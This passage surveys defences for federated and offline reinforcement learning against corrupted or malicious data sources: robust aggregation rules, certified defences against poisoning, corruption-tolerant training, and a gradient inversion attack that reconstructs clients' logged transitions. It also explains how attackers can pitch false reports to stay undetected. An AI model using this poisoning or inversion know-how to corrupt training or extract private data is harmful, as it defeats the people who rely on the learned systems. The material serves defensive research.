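The averaging limits how large a false value an attacker can hide. If single targets have a standard deviation of 20, the average of 400 targets has a standard deviation of 1. A false value 20 too high would look ordinary among single targets but would stand out among the averages. In standard federated Q-learning, clients update their own tables many times between exchanges, so the tables of honest clients drift apart and false ones become harder to detect.

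In the next table, $N$ is the number of clients, $T$ is the number of samples per client, and ε is the share of clients that are malicious. λ is the smallest share of any client's data that falls on a single state-action pair. The error is the largest mistake in any Q-value, omitting constants, most logarithmic factors and the dependence on the discount factor.

| | Robust Fed-Q | Robust Async-Fed-Q |
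|---|---|---|
| Each client's data | Samples of every action in every state at every step | Runs of its own fixed behaviour policy |
| Server's rule | Median of means | Trimmed mean |
| Malicious share allowed | Below 1/16 | Below 1/2 |
| Error from limited data | $1/\sqrt{NT}$ | $1/\sqrt{\lambda NT}$ |
| Error from attackers | $\sqrt{\varepsilon/T}$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\sqrt{\lambda T}$ |

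The median of means divides the clients into groups, averages the updates in each group and takes the median of those averages. In both methods, more data from each honest client reduces both the sampling error and the error caused by attackers, while adding clients reduces only the sampling error. For Robust Async-Fed-Q with 100 clients, the error caused by attackers becomes the larger of the two when roughly a tenth of the clients are malicious. Another theorem shows that, even if the server receives the raw data, no algorithm can avoid an error of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of malicious clients and $T$ is the amount of data per client.

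The number of communication rounds grows only with the logarithm of $NT$. The discount factor is more of a problem, because both error bounds grow with $1/(1-\gamma)^{2.5}$, which is 100,000 at the TurtleBot's setting of $\gamma = 0.99$.

Robust Async-Fed-Q comes closest to the offline problem. Its clients follow fixed behaviour policies and never use the shared Q-table to choose actions, so its data could come from successive blocks of a log. But its basic theorem requires every client's behaviour policy to take every action in every state. Data covering only a good policy's actions are not enough, because the method does not use pessimism.

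A second version lets clients cover different parts of the table. For each state-action pair, the server uses only the clients that have data on it, and most of those must be honest. The theorem also requires a minimum number of clients per pair. With 100 states, 50 actions, a million samples per client and a 5 per cent chance of failure, at least 57 clients must cover each pair. If only one client has logged an action, as with client B and the wide door in the earlier example, the method cannot detect a false record.

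In a simulation with 2,000 clients, two malicious clients were enough to make plain averaging useless, while the error of Robust Async-Fed-Q stayed around 0.01 with 20 malicious clients. Four types of attack had almost the same effect on Robust Async-Fed-Q, but that test included only five malicious clients, so it provides little evidence about larger groups of attackers.

In simulations, Robust Fed-Q worked with fewer clients than its proof requires. For 10 states, five actions and 25,000 samples per client, the proof requires about 1,300 clients even if all are honest. Maity and Mitra simulated at most 1,000, a tenth of them malicious, and the method still came close to the correct values.

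The proof for Robust Async-Fed-Q on continuous runs relies on discarding most transitions so that the remaining ones are nearly independent. In a small test with 8,400 transitions per client, the error was 4.98 when keeping only every 140th transition, as the theory prescribes, and 0.02 when keeping all of them.

### Filtering and privacy

All these filters require the server to inspect each client's update, which can reveal the client's logs. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) reconstructs transitions from the critic gradients that clients upload. The attacker has access to the server and to a sample of similar data 0.3 per cent the size of the training set. The attack starts with a random transition, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the transition until that gradient matches the uploaded one.

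Several transitions can produce the same gradient, because the reward and next state affect the gradient only through the Bellman target. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of −1 followed by a state worth 60 gives a target of 58.4, and so does a reward of 9 followed by a state worth 49.9. Among such transitions, the attack favours those with typical states, possible rewards and next states that fit a model of the environment's dynamics.

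He and Anle tested the attack on offline clients that trained with BCQ, among others. The attack took 17 seconds to recover the state almost exactly from the gradient of a single Hopper transition. With a batch of ten transitions, it took 91 seconds and the squared error was about 250 times as large, though still only 0.0003. In Pong, where the states are images, the attack often produced only noise from batches of more than three transitions.

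FEDORA's clients are probably harder to attack in this way, since they send parameters after hundreds of training steps on batches of 256. He and Anle did not test such updates. Clients that upload gradients from small batches are much more exposed.

They also measured what several defences cost on Hopper.

| Defence | Policy's return | Squared error of recovered states |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with variance 0.00001 | 95.5 | 0.000001 |
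| Noise with variance 0.001 | 73.5 | 0.0018 |
| Noise with variance 0.01 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Gradients rounded to 8 bits | 70.3 | 0.038 |
| Gradients rounded to 4 bits | 34.6 | 0.21 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 93.7 | 0.79 |

Noise strong enough to hide the states also ruined the policy. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up numbers without decrypting them, protected the data and preserved the return, but it took a lot of computation. The paper's main text describes encryption as an imperfect defence, but encryption worked well in the detailed results.

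Encryption that reveals only the sum of the updates also prevents filtering. In this section's first example, the server would learn only that the five changes to parameter 1 add up to 108. It could not tell that one client had sent 100 or compute a median.

Encrypting sums within small groups could be a compromise. The server would see one total per group, which is all the median of means requires from each bucket. The grouped ensemble could also work this way, with plain averaging inside each group. Its theorems would still hold because they allow any aggregation rule, so five unanimous groups would tolerate two malicious clients. But in tests by Fang and colleagues, nine attackers among 30 clients defeated the grouped ensemble with plain averaging. Smaller groups would isolate attackers better but hide each client's update among fewer others.

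## What protects learning when some of the data sources are corrupted?

The filters in the previous section compare whole updates, usually networks with thousands of parameters. With fixed logs, a server can instead compare what each client recorded for a particular state and action. How much this finer comparison helps depends on whether false records can appear anywhere in the data or only in a few clients' logs.

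### When any record may be false

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who reads the whole log and replaces a share ε of its records with anything at all. They prove that no algorithm can reliably get closer to the best policy than a shortfall of order

$$d\,H\,\varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a run and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. If the Q-function is a table, $d$ is the number of state-action pairs.

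The proof rests on the state-action pair with the fewest records. With 20 pairs, at least one has no more than 5 per cent of the log. An attacker who may change one per cent of all records can make all of those changes there and control a fifth of that pair's records. If rewards are 0 or 1, changing a fifth of them from 0 to 1 can raise the pair's average from 0.5 to 0.7. If another action in the same state has an average reward of 0.6, the learner can't tell from the log whether the rare action's true average is 0.7, which makes it the better choice, or 0.5, which makes it the worse one. Whichever action the learner picks, it loses 0.1 in one of the two cases. If the choice recurs at each of 20 steps, the loss is 2.

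A longer log doesn't help, because the number of records the attacker can corrupt grows with it. In a log of a million records, one per cent is 10,000 false ones, and the average still moves by 0.2. The bound holds even if the attacker changes only rewards and the learner chose beforehand how often to try each action. Unlike in ordinary robust statistics, the unavoidable error here grows with the number of dimensions, because the learner has to estimate a separate value for every pair and the attacker can concentrate on one of them. With 100 pairs and one per cent corruption, the attacker may control every record of the rarest pair.

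Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes fairly close to this limit. It runs value iteration backwards from the last step, as in the earlier pessimistic method, but replaces ordinary least squares with a regression method that tolerates outliers. If the log explores every feature well, the error from corruption is proportional to the corrupted share ε, and the algorithm needs neither a penalty nor knowledge of ε. If the log covers only what a good policy does, it needs a penalty for possible corruption, and the error is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so cutting the corrupted share to a quarter only halves the error.

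Setting that penalty requires knowing ε or a close upper limit on it. Suppose 10 per cent of a log's records are left turns with an average reward of 0.75, and the rest are right turns with an average of 0.5. The log may be clean, or left turns may really earn an average of 0.25 and an attacker may have changed half of their records, 5 per cent of the log, from 0 to 1. An algorithm that learns the best policy from every clean log must turn left here, which loses 0.25 per decision if the log is corrupted. Turning right loses the same amount if the log is clean. A robot learning online could find out which is true by turning left a few hundred times, but Zhang and colleagues prove that without full coverage, no offline algorithm can do well in both cases.

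These results are for linear models. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) describes later work that extends corruption robustness to nonlinear models by weighting records according to their uncertainty.

### What the sender's name adds

In a federation, the server knows which client sent each message. If only a few clients are malicious, the false records are all in those clients' logs, so the attacker cannot spread them wherever they would do the most harm.

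Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this is worth. Take $m$ clients with $n$ records each, a noise level of σ per record and a corrupted share α. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best achievable error in an estimated average is

$$\underbrace{\sigma\Big(\alpha+\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}\Big)}_{\text{sources unknown}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\Big(\alpha+\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\Big)}_{\text{sources known}}.$$

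With 20 clients, 400 records each, a noise level of 20 and 20 per cent corruption, the errors are about 4.2 and 0.42. With 40,000 records each, they fall to 4.0 and 0.04. The robust Q-learning methods of Maity and Mitra rely on this averaging effect. The advantage disappears if an attacker can insert a few false records into every client's log, for instance through a faulty sensor model that all the robots share.

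Real logs differ in length, and a corrupted source can claim to have any number of records. Chen and colleagues designed Weighted-Clique for this situation. Each source reports its average for the quantity being estimated and the number of records behind that average.

1. The server finds the count in position $2\alpha m+1$, from the largest down, and lowers every higher count to that value.
2. It draws a confidence interval around each average $\hat x_j$, using the capped count $\tilde n_j$ and an allowed failure probability δ:

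$$\hat x_j\;\pm\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\tilde n_j}}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}.$$

3. It keeps the largest group of clients whose intervals all share a point.
4. It averages that group's reports, weighted by the capped counts.

In this invented example, five clients report the value of a left turn, and the true value is 60. One client may be corrupt, so the cap is the third-largest count. The noise level is 20 and δ is 0.05.

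| Client | Claimed records | Capped count | Reported average | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 225 | 61 | 56.7 to 65.3 |
| B | 225 | 225 | 59 | 54.7 to 63.3 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 57 | 50.5 to 63.5 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 62 | 55.5 to 68.5 |
| E (false) | 10,000 | 225 | 90 | 85.7 to 94.3 |

The intervals of A, B, C and D all contain the range from 56.7 to 63.3, and E's interval overlaps none of them. The server drops E and gets 59.8. An average weighted by the claimed counts would have been 87.7.

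Client E could still raise the result to 61.9 with a subtler lie, because it could report up to about 67.7 and stay in the group. Without the cap, E could report 63.9, keep the weight of its 10,000 claimed records and pull the average to 63.6. If every client had a hundred times as many records, the intervals would be a tenth as wide, and a client could misreport by only a tenth as much and stay in the group.

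The cap also reduces the weight of honest data, since client A's 400 records count as 225. Chen and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Malicious clients can imitate the honest clients with the longest logs by reporting just as many records with a slightly different average. The server can then use only the remaining clients' data to tell which group is honest, so its error cannot fall below what those data allow, even if it knows that the remaining clients are honest.

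### From averages to a policy

Byzan-PEVI, the offline algorithm of Chen and colleagues, applies Weighted-Clique inside pessimistic value iteration. It requires that the states and actions be few enough to list in a table and that all honest clients face the same environment.

1. The algorithm starts at the last step of the task and works backwards.
2. For each state and action, it takes every client's count and its average of $r+V(s')$, where $V$ is the value already computed for the following step.
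3. If at least $2\alpha m+1$ clients have data on the pair, it combines their averages with Weighted-Clique and subtracts the possible error as a penalty.
4. If fewer clients have data, it gives the pair the lowest possible value, zero.
5. It picks the action with the highest penalised value in each state and moves one step back.

The combining rule needs only averages and counts, so clients could keep their logs local, but they would have to exchange messages with the server at each of the $H$ steps. The algorithm also needs a value for α.

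The theorem compares the learned policy with any fixed policy that the logs might support. If the corrupted share is below one third, then with high probability the shortfall is at most

$$2Hp\;+\;c\,H^2\sqrt{S}\,\sqrt{\kappa\,\kappa_{\text{even}}}\;\frac{1+\alpha\sqrt m}{\sqrt K}.$$

$S$ is the number of states, $K$ is the total number of honest runs, and $c$ contains constants and logarithms. With 20 clients and 20 per cent corruption, $1+\alpha\sqrt m$ is 1.9, so the attackers nearly double this part of the bound, apart from constants.

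The coverage ratio κ compares how often the good policy visits a state with how often the right action appears there in the honest logs, much like the coefficient $C^*$. The factor $\kappa_{\text{even}}$ measures how unevenly those records are spread across the honest clients, and equals 1 if they all have the same number. If 15 honest clients each have 100 records of a state-action pair and a sixteenth has 2,000, $\kappa_{\text{even}}$ is 2.2, which exactly cancels the benefit of the extra 1,900 records.

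The last quantity, $p$, is the expected number of steps per run at which the good policy needs a pair that too few honest clients have logged. More runs shrink the rest of the bound, but $p$ stays the same if the same clients keep logging the same pairs. If the policy needs such a pair at exactly one step of every run, $p$ is 1 and the bound is at least $2H$. A run can earn at most $H$, so the theorem then guarantees nothing.

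### Nine witnesses instead of one

If four of 20 clients may be corrupt, "too few" means fewer than nine. Eight reports about a doorway could come from four honest robots and four corrupt ones, and no rule could tell the two groups apart. With nine reports, at least five are honest. Malicious clients can also stay silent, so the guarantee requires reports from nine honest clients.

| Corrupt clients allowed for, out of 20 | Honest clients that must have logged the pair | Honest clients there are |
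|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 5 | 18 |
| 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 6 | 13 | 14 |
| 7 | 15 | 13 |

The last row shows why the limit is one third. Once seven clients may be corrupt, too few honest ones remain to meet the requirement, even if all of them have logged the pair.

The theorems for honest clients apply to the first row. In that case, two robots could each supply half of a good path, because only one honest client needed to have recorded each action. Allowing for even one corrupted client raises the requirement to three honest clients at every point on the path. Recruiting more clients does not relax this requirement if the corrupted share stays the same. Among 100 clients with 20 per cent corruption, 41 honest ones need to have logged each state-action pair.

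Robustness here conflicts directly with the main reason for federating, because a client is most valuable to the others when it has seen something they have not. If only one robot has logged the wide door, as in the earlier example, the others have no data to check its report against. Byzan-PEVI therefore gives the door a value of zero, and the robots keep using the narrow one.

Whether that is the right choice depends on the consequences of a mistake. In the earlier obstacle example, missing the left turn was much less harmful than a collision, so caution was the better choice. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a treatment that one other site recommends might reason the same way. If the promised gain were large and the possible harm small, ignoring the recommendation would be the worse policy.

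In online learning, Chen and colleagues avoid much of the problem by having all honest agents run the same policy, so that they gather similar amounts of data on the same situations. Owners of existing logs cannot change how their data was collected. But a maker of cleaning robots could plan for overlap before collecting data, for example by sending several robots through each type of doorway. This would require extra runs that look redundant under the theorems that assume honest clients.

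### Certificates by vote

Bounds of this kind show how error grows with corruption, but their constants are too loose to check a particular trained policy. A certificate is a limit on the effect of corruption, computed for one policy. For example, it may guarantee that a given action cannot change if at most six trajectories are false.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave the first practical certificates against poisoning of offline data. It sorts the logged trajectories into $u$ parts with a hash function, which for video games is based on the sum of all pixel values. It then trains a separate policy on each part and chooses each action by a vote among the policies. Each trajectory's part depends only on that trajectory, so adding or removing one affects a single policy. COPA counts replacing a trajectory as two changes, because the new version may land in a different part and so two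 policies can be affected.

The vote then has the same guarantee as the grouped ensemble in the previous section, with parts of the data in place of groups of clients. If 32 of 50 policies choose left and 18 choose right, left remains the chosen action after up to seven changes, or up to six if right would win a tie.

In some games a few moments decide the outcome, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Breakout, and the policies may disagree at those moments. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried adding up the votes from several recent steps. The table shows results for 50 policies trained with DQN, a standard Q-learning method for video games.

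| | Freeway | Breakout | Highway driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of one policy trained on all data | 12.0 | 97.6 | 28.9 |
| Return with a vote at each step | 11.0 | 60.3 | 29.1 |
| Return with votes from four steps | 11.7 | 15.0 | 13.4 |
| Average changes tolerated, vote at each step | 16.8 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| Average changes tolerated, votes from four steps | 17.2 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

In Freeway the player mostly walks straight across a road, so recent votes are a good guide to the current one. In the other two tasks the right action changes quickly, and using old votes ruins the policy without making it safer. The Breakout returns vary so much from run to run that the loss from splitting the data is uncertain.

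The number of policies limits how many changes a certificate can cover. With 50 policies, even a unanimous vote tolerates at most 25 changes, however long the log is. For Freeway, which has 121,892 trajectories, that is about 0.02 per cent of the data. Using more policies raises this limit but leaves each one with less data to learn from.

A safe action in one state doesn't guarantee a good run, because a successful attack in another state can lead the policy to states it wouldn't otherwise reach. COPA therefore also searches for a lower bound on the total reward. For a given number of changes, it works out which actions the attacker could force in each state, follows every resulting run and reports the lowest reward. If the attacker can choose between two actions at each of ten steps, there may be 1,024 runs to follow. Wu and colleagues could search only the first 400 steps of Freeway and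 75 of Breakout, by which point the unattacked policy had earned rewards of just 4 and 2. The search also requires a fixed starting point and an environment without randomness, so it can't be used for a real robot.

### Certificates from noisy training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, obtain certificates from differential privacy, a technique for hiding whether any one record was in the training data. Training limits each record's influence and adds random noise, so changing a few records can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited factor. This limit protects patients' privacy and also restricts the effect of false patient records.

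For an attack of a given size, let η be the resulting privacy loss, $b$ the highest possible return and δ a small allowance for failure. If all returns are positive, the expected return after the attack is at least

$$e^{-\eta}\,\big(J(\pi)-b\,\delta\big).$$

When δ is negligible, a privacy loss of 0.69 guarantees at least half of the clean return. Larger attacks increase η, which weakens the guarantee. A second version of the formula uses another measure of privacy loss and is often tighter. Unlike COPA's search, both versions allow random environments and continuous actions, and their guarantees apply to the average return over all runs instead of the return from a single run.

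Liu and colleagues also certify single actions. They train 50 policies with different noise and take the most common choice. If 80 per cent choose left, 20 per cent choose right and η is 0.5, an attack can lower left's share to no less than 49 per cent and raise right's to no more than 33 per cent, so left remains the most common choice. In practice they also allow for the error in estimating these shares from 50 policies, and the certificates hold with 99.9 per cent confidence.

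The next table again uses DQN. The tolerated changes are averages over the steps of a run.

| Game | Training | Clean return | Changed trajectories tolerated per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | no certificate |
| Freeway | Noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | no certificate |
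| Breakout | Noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |

At about the same clean return, noisy training tolerates nearly six times as many changes as COPA in Freeway but only slightly more in Breakout. The loss in return from noise also depends on the learning method. With C51, a relative of DQN, the strongest noise cut the Breakout return from 389 to 103. On the continuous HalfCheetah task, IQL's return fell less, from 96.5 to 83.4.

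In their headline comparison, Liu and colleagues report that their method guarantees at least half of the return in Freeway with 7.17 per cent of trajectories poisoned, against 0.008 per cent for COPA. The two percentages evidently refer to different datasets, so their roughly 900-fold ratio overstates the improvement. The COPA figure makes sense only for the 121,892 trajectories in the COPA paper, because 0.008 per cent of the 976 that Liu and colleagues used would be less than a tenth of one trajectory. In numbers of trajectories, their method tolerates about 70 poisoned in Freeway against 10 for COPA, and about 75 against 16 in Breakout. That is still a clear improvement, and it is somewhat larger for replaced trajectories, which COPA counts twice.

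If 20 clients held equal shares of the 976 Freeway trajectories, a corrupt client could supply about 49 false ones. COPA's hash would scatter these over most of the 50 parts, more than the 25 changes that a unanimous vote tolerates. The grouped ensemble avoids this by dividing the data by client. The privacy-based certificate covers 70 trajectories, enough to include one client's whole log, but guarantees only half the return. It also assumes that every training step limits influence and adds noise as prescribed. A client that trains locally and sends its own update could skip both, so the certificate covers false trajectories in a client's log but not a falsified network update.

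### Training that tolerates bad records

Most practical methods come without certificates. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, added random noise to the states, actions, rewards or next states of 30 per cent of the transitions in a log and trained existing methods on the corrupted log. EDAC, one of the best methods on clean data, performed much worse. IQL held up well against all but corrupted next states, and behaviour cloning's performance fell by only 0.4 per cent on average. Tests on IQL's parts suggested that its final step matters most. In that step the actor imitates logged actions, some weighted more than others, which keeps it fairly close to the log even when a value estimate is badly wrong.

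Corrupted next states harm learning by distorting the critic's targets. If noise moves a robot's recorded position from the edge of an obstacle to the edge of the target, the estimated value of its next state jumps. A few targets then contain enormous errors, which dominate a squared loss. Yang and colleagues made three changes to IQL to create Robust IQL (RIQL).

They rescale all states so that no measurement dominates because of its units. They also replace the critic's squared loss with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors $x$ up to a threshold $k$ and grows in a straight line beyond it:

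$$\ell(x)=\begin{cases}x^2/(2k) & \text{if } |x|\le k\\ |x|-k/2 & \text{if } |x|>k.\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 10, the gradient of the critic's loss with respect to the error is 0.5 for an error of 5 and 1 for errors of both 10 and 1,000. With a squared loss, the gradient would be 200 times as large for the error of 1,000 as for the error of 5.

RIQL's third change is to train several critics and use a low quantile of their estimates. IQL normally uses the lower of two critics' estimates, a form of pessimism that penalises corrupted data but can make training unstable. If five critics estimate −300, 52, 55, 57 and 60, the minimum is −300, whereas the 25 per cent quantile is 52. Yang and colleagues report that RIQL was highly robust to every kind of corruption they tried.

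Their theorem for IQL bounds the loss from corruption by a term proportional to $\sqrt{\zeta/N}$, where ζ is the total corruption over all $N$ records. The term vanishes as $N$ grows only if ζ grows more slowly than $N$. If 30 per cent of records are always bad, the term does not vanish, as expected from the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues. The main analysis also assumes that the value function is correct, though false next states damage it.

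Random noise is also a milder test than a targeted attack. IQL withstood one of the earlier targeted attacks better than CQL did, but the policy contrast attack and the backdoor in *BAFFLE* still seriously harmed IQL. Weighted imitation gives little protection against a false record that carries a high reward.

### A small trusted set

An owner who can vouch for a few trajectories has another option. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, train a classifier to tell trusted trajectories from those in the main log. If it gives a trajectory a probability $q$ of being from the trusted set, the trajectory gets the weight

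$$w=\frac{q}{1-q},\quad\text{kept between 0.001 and 2},$$

and a policy learns to imitate the main log with these weights. A trajectory that the classifier cannot place, with $q$ at 0.5, has a weight of 1. One that looks foreign, at 0.1, has a weight of 0.11. The method does not need to know how the attacker altered the data.

The proof shows that the weighted log can replace a clean one, up to errors from limited data and an imperfect classifier. Pandian and Baheri describe this guarantee as independent of the amount of corruption, which is true only if the upper limit on the weights is high enough. If a share α of the log is corrupt, clean trajectories need weights of up to $1/(1-\alpha)$ to compensate, so the limit of 2 is enough only while at most half of the log is corrupt.

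In tests on four simulated robots, the weighted method kept over 80 per cent of its clean-data performance with up to 60 per cent of trajectories corrupted. Plain behaviour cloning kept roughly half at 60 per cent corruption. The corruption took the form of noise in states or actions, shuffled next states, or inverted rewards. Inverted rewards are an easy test for the weighted method because imitation ignores rewards. The method beat the best of three baselines in 93 per cent of comparisons, and lost by 3 to 7 per cent in the rest, where corruption was light.

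The most striking result, and the hardest to believe, is that the method kept a return above 10,000 on HalfCheetah when every trajectory had corrupted actions, while plain behaviour cloning fell to about 2,500. The method uses the trusted set only to choose the weights, and it trains the policy on the main log. If every trajectory in that log is corrupted, there are no clean ones to favour, and giving them all the same low weight would produce the same policy as plain cloning. The theory doesn't cover this case, and the paper gives no explanation that fits it.

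The trusted set was also large, at 20 per cent of the expert trajectories, and the attacks were not designed to imitate it. An attacker who knew what trusted runs looked like could change a few steps in otherwise normal trajectories, as backdoor attacks do. For a federation, mistakenly discounting honest data may be a bigger problem than missing an attack. If an honest robot drives through a doorway missing from the trusted set, the classifier will give those runs little weight until someone the owner trusts has driven through it too.
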